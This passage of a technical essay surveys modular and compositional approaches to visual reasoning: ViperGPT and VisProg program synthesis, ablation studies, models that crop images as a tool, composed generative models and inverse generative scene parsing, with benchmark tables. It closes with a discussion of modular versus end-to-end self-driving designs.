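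Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, used a similar design in which Codex, a language model trained on code, writes ordinary Python. Codex receives the question and a description of the available functions. One example asks how many muffins each child in a picture can have for it to be fair. The program works like this:

1. It calls the function find("muffin"), which runs a detector named GLIP on the picture and returns eight image patches.
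2. It calls find("kid"), which returns two patches.
3. It counts the patches in each list and divides 8 by 2, rounding down if necessary, to get 4.

The division works for any combination of counts with at least one child. But the answer depends entirely on the detector's counts. If GLIP missed one muffin, the program would return 3, and if it missed both children, the program would try to divide by zero and crash. A program can help when a question combines familiar steps in a new way, but it can't help the detector recognize an unfamiliar combination in the picture itself, such as a bright blue muffin.

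VisProg scored 2.7 points higher on a sample of GQA questions than the question-answering model it used as a module. On the same benchmark, ViperGPT scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2, a vision-language model that was one of its modules. ViperGPT's advantage was larger at locating objects from descriptions, where it scored 72.0%, compared with 55.0% for GLIP alone. Neither study controlled which combinations the component models had seen in training, so these gains aren't direct evidence of compositional generalization.

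### How much the combination adds

BLIP-2 can answer questions about pictures by itself, so ViperGPT's success might come more from BLIP-2 than from the programs. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) tested this. The original ViperGPT, which used a different selection of modules for each task, scored an average of 8.7 points higher than BLIP-2 on two benchmarks. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave it the same full set of modules for every task, it scored an average of 0.8 points lower than BLIP-2. They didn't have the original task-specific prompts, which may explain part of the drop.

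They also removed BLIP-2 from the system, then tried a version in which BLIP-2 was the only module. In that version, a program could still ask BLIP-2 several simple questions and process the answers in Python. For the four benchmarks with open-ended answers, the table gives accuracy as judged by a language model:

| Benchmark | BLIP-2 alone | ViperGPT, all modules | ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 |
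|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 64.8% | 63.9% | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| GQA | 51.1% | 52.6% | 46.9% | 45.5% |
| OK-VQA | 59.5% | 57.1% | 49.6% | 53.0% |
| A-OKVQA | 63.5% | 61.7% | 44.9% | 57.8% |
| A-OKVQA, multiple choice | 26.2% | 52.9% | 43.1% | 58.9% |
| ScienceQA, multiple choice | 37.0% | 36.0% | 33.2% | 47.7% |

On open-ended questions, the full ViperGPT system did better than BLIP-2 only on GQA, whose questions are designed to require several steps. Its large lead on multiple-choice A-OKVQA probably has another cause. BLIP-2 did well on that benchmark when it could answer freely but scored close to chance when it had to choose among the options. ViperGPT used another language model to match its answer to the closest option, and BLIP-2 alone didn't.

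A system can also break a question into steps without writing code. Khandelwal and colleagues had a language model generate follow-up questions in plain English, one at a time, for BLIP-2 to answer. On open-ended questions, this method reached 92% of the score of a comparable ViperGPT, and on multiple-choice questions it scored 12% higher on average. Some of ViperGPT's programs crashed, including 12 to 18% of those for multiple-choice questions.

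This is a useful correction to the early claims for visual programming, though it concerns models from 2022 and 2023. Researchers still work on the method. In the 2025 study *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, the newer language model DeepSeek-V3 writes VisProg programs for training. The training starts with programs that make one call to a vision model and works up to programs that make four.

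### Models that crop and zoom for themselves

In many current systems, the model that writes the program also processes the image. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced the ability of o3 and o4-mini to crop, zoom and rotate an image while reasoning about it, without calling separate specialized models. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a similar feature from Google. Gemini writes and runs Python code to change the image, then processes the result and either answers or tries something else. For example, it counts the fingers on a hand by drawing a numbered box around each one. Google reports that running code improves quality by 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks.

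Unlike VisProg, such a model can change its plan after seeing an intermediate result. It is also less modular, because one large network does most of the perception and the tools might only crop images or do calculations. Developers can still add an outside detector as a tool. Google has since extended the approach to video, where the model chooses which parts to watch and at what speed. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) reports up to 7% higher accuracy and up to 88% fewer tokens than with a fixed frame rate.

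Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, compared nine models with and without a cropping tool. Their 300 questions concern tiny details in crowded pictures, such as the title of one book on a full shelf. In 99% of the questions, the relevant region covers at most 1% of the image. As a control, they also let the models use a cropping tool that returned only black images. These are the results for four of the models:

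| Model | No tool | Cropping tool | Tool returns black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.3% | 56.0% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.1% | 48.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 31.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 8.3% | 11.4% | 7.7% |

The majority answer of three people scored 63.0%. The whole gain disappeared when the tool returned black images, so the models were using what it showed them. GPT-5.4 made about 11 crops per question and Gemini 3.1 Pro fewer than four, but more cropping didn't mean better answers.

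However, the gain is weak evidence about whether modularity helps, because cropping gave the models extra visual information, which would help almost any design. Without the tool, they had only a reduced view of the whole picture, in which the detail was usually illegible. The researchers also chose questions that a model couldn't answer at a glance, so the gains on everyday questions are probably smaller.

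Scores on older benchmarks depend much less on the crops. OpenAI reported 95.7% for its new method on V*, a test of finding small objects. Chen and colleagues found that all nine models still scored between 76% and 87% on V* with black images. A high score on V* is therefore weak evidence that a model has used its tools well.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied six open-weight models on five benchmarks. Allowing each model to use its tools changed accuracy by −3.7 to +21.3 points. They then replaced every crop the tools returned with one from a random part of the same image. For two of the models, DeepEyes and Thyme, accuracy changed by less than two points on every benchmark, so the contents of the crops hardly mattered. Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6% on V*. It often flagged the crop as wrong and kept requesting new ones until it reached the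 limit on tool calls. Forcing it to answer at that point recovered only part of the loss.

Writing a tool call can help a model even without the tool's output. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026), models learned to write down what they were looking for and where to crop, but received a short placeholder instead of the cropped image. On a set of six benchmarks, they did at least as well as models trained with the real crops. Deciding where to look may provide much of the benefit on these tests. Similarly, in Khandelwal and colleagues' study, dividing a question into steps provided much of the benefit without code.

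### Small generative models combined

A system can also combine its parts by multiplying probabilities. Du and Kaelbling (2024), in *Compositional Generative Modeling*, argue that researchers should build large generative systems from small generative models, each of which covers only some of the variables. Suppose a scene has four variables, A, B, C and D, with ten values each. A single model of all four has to learn the probabilities of 10⁴, or 10,000, combinations. But if only C and D affect each other, then

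p(A, B, C, D) ∝ p(A) p(B) p(C, D),

and three small models have to learn 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 probabilities. The combined model can also handle a new combination of A and B, provided that each value is familiar.

Multiplying the models' probabilities imposes several requirements at once, because an image gets a high probability only if every model gives it a reasonably high one. For instance, a system can draw a scene from a three-sentence description by multiplying the probabilities from three models, each conditioned on one sentence. Similarly, one model can give high probability to paths that are possible in a maze, and a second can give higher probability to paths that end at a given goal. Their product gives possible paths to the goal, even if nobody trained a model on that task.

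Sampling from the product is difficult because adding up the corrections that several image generators make at each denoising step doesn't give correct samples. Du and Kaelbling describe a remedy that repeats the correction several times at each noise level, which takes more computation.

Their evidence is mostly small demonstrations. In a simulated maze, a model built from short pieces of trajectory predicted movement more accurately than a single model when both had little training data. In a less convincing example, five copies of GPT-3.5 together scored 58.0% on mathematics problems, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4. The margins of error overlap, and the five copies discussed the same problem rather than specializing in different parts of it.

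Du and Kaelbling acknowledge that someone usually has to specify in advance how the models fit together. Methods that discover the parts from data assume that the parts are independent, so misleading correlations in real data can cause them to find the wrong parts. The argument that systems built from several models need less data therefore depends on knowing the scene's structure, as do the earlier arguments for modular networks.

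### Finding objects by inverting a generator

*Compositional Scene Understanding through Inverse Generative Modeling* (Wang, Dauwels and Du, 2025) uses a generator of this kind for perception. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise added to an image. For each object, the network makes a partial prediction given the object's location, and these predictions should add up to the noise. The same network handles every object, so a scene with more objects only needs more terms in the sum.

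To find the objects in a new image, the program works backward:

1. It guesses a number of objects and a location for each.
2. It adds known noise to the image and checks how well the combined prediction matches that noise.
3. It adjusts the locations to reduce the error and repeats the process. It starts from several random sets of locations, because a single search can get stuck, and drops the poor ones along the way.
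4. If the number of objects is unknown, it tries each possibility (from three to eight, for example) and keeps the one with the lowest error.

The researchers trained the system on CLEVR scenes with three to five objects and tested it on scenes with six to eight. This is a test of productivity. The table shows the share of objects that each system located to within a small error:

| System | 3–5 objects | 6–8 objects |
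|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| Slot Attention | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| DINOSAUR | 82.5% | 59.0% |
| Generative classifier, not built from parts | 82.2% | 58.7% |
| Composed generator, one starting point | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| Composed generator, several starting points | 94.7% | 85.3% |

With a single starting point, the composed generator did worse than the slot models on familiar scene sizes but better on larger ones, where it lost less than five points. The composition therefore seems to help with larger scenes, while the extra starting points improve accuracy at every scene size. The generative classifier also uses a generator to interpret images, but it lost more than 23 points on larger scenes. Brady and colleagues found that inverting a decoder helped with new combinations, and the generative classifier's loss suggests that the decoder's structure matters as well. ResNet-50 failed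 even on familiar scene sizes, so we can't infer from its score how well a good monolithic detector would do.

The other two tests are less informative. In one, systems learned to recognize black hair, glasses and smiles on women's faces and were tested on men's. The composed generator got all three right for 65.6% of the men and ResNet-50 for 62.2%, a much smaller difference. No men appeared in training, so this was closer to extrapolation than to recombination. In the other test, the researchers combined copies of Stable Diffusion to name the two animals in a photograph. Accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 70.4% for one copy with a combined prompt, but the test set was small and had only three possible pairs of animals.

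When the properties have a fixed set of values, the program checks every combination, which soon becomes too slow. The researchers also offer a faster search that adjusts the descriptions gradually. A more basic limitation is that the sum leaves out interactions between objects, such as occlusion.

### Driving systems

Driving companies have put systems with different degrees of modularity on public roads. In release notes from early 2024, Tesla described version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software as using a single end-to-end network for city driving, which had replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code. "End-to-end" refers to how the network was trained, so it may still be divided into modules.

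Mobileye has defended a more modular design, which it called a "compound AI system" in 2024. Its plan for driverless cars has one perception system that uses cameras, another that uses radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and explicit safety rules for planning. This design fits Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument for testing the parts separately.

Waymo described a mixture of the two approaches in December 2025. One part of its model combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and another predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Engineers can train the two parts together, and the parts exchange learned vectors as well as explicit descriptions of objects and roads. A separate layer then checks the proposed path. All three companies revise their software often, so these descriptions may be out of date in some details.

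The companies' crash rates can't be used to compare their software designs, because many other differences could explain why one fleet has fewer crashes. Waymo's driverless cars use several kinds of sensor and detailed maps, and they operate in selected areas. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, and most of the miles driven with its software have been in customers' cars, on a much wider range of roads, with a driver supervising. A supervising driver can prevent a crash that the software would have caused, or fail to react because the software usually works. Many of Mobileye's products only assist a driver.

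Even a fair comparison of total crashes would reveal little about how well a system handles new combinations, because most driving is routine. Suppose one crash in a hundred involves a combination absent from training. A design that prevented half of those crashes would lower the total by only 0.5%, which would be very hard to detect.

A better test would use one company's cars and recordings. Engineers would search the recordings for rare combinations of common elements, such as a horse on a highway at night, and keep every example of some of those combinations out of training. They would then train a monolithic network and a modular one on the same remaining sensor data, with the same labels and a similar amount of computation, and test both on the held-out scenes. If one design mishandled 2% of those scenes and the other 1%, reliably detecting the difference would take roughly 800 to 2,400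 scenes, depending on how often both failed on the same ones.

Recorded scenes are enough to test whether a system detects the horse, but they can't fully test planning, because the other drivers in a recording don't react if the system brakes earlier than the original car did. To test planning fully, the engineers would need a simulator in which other road users respond, and they would have to check that it simulated the rare scene realistically.
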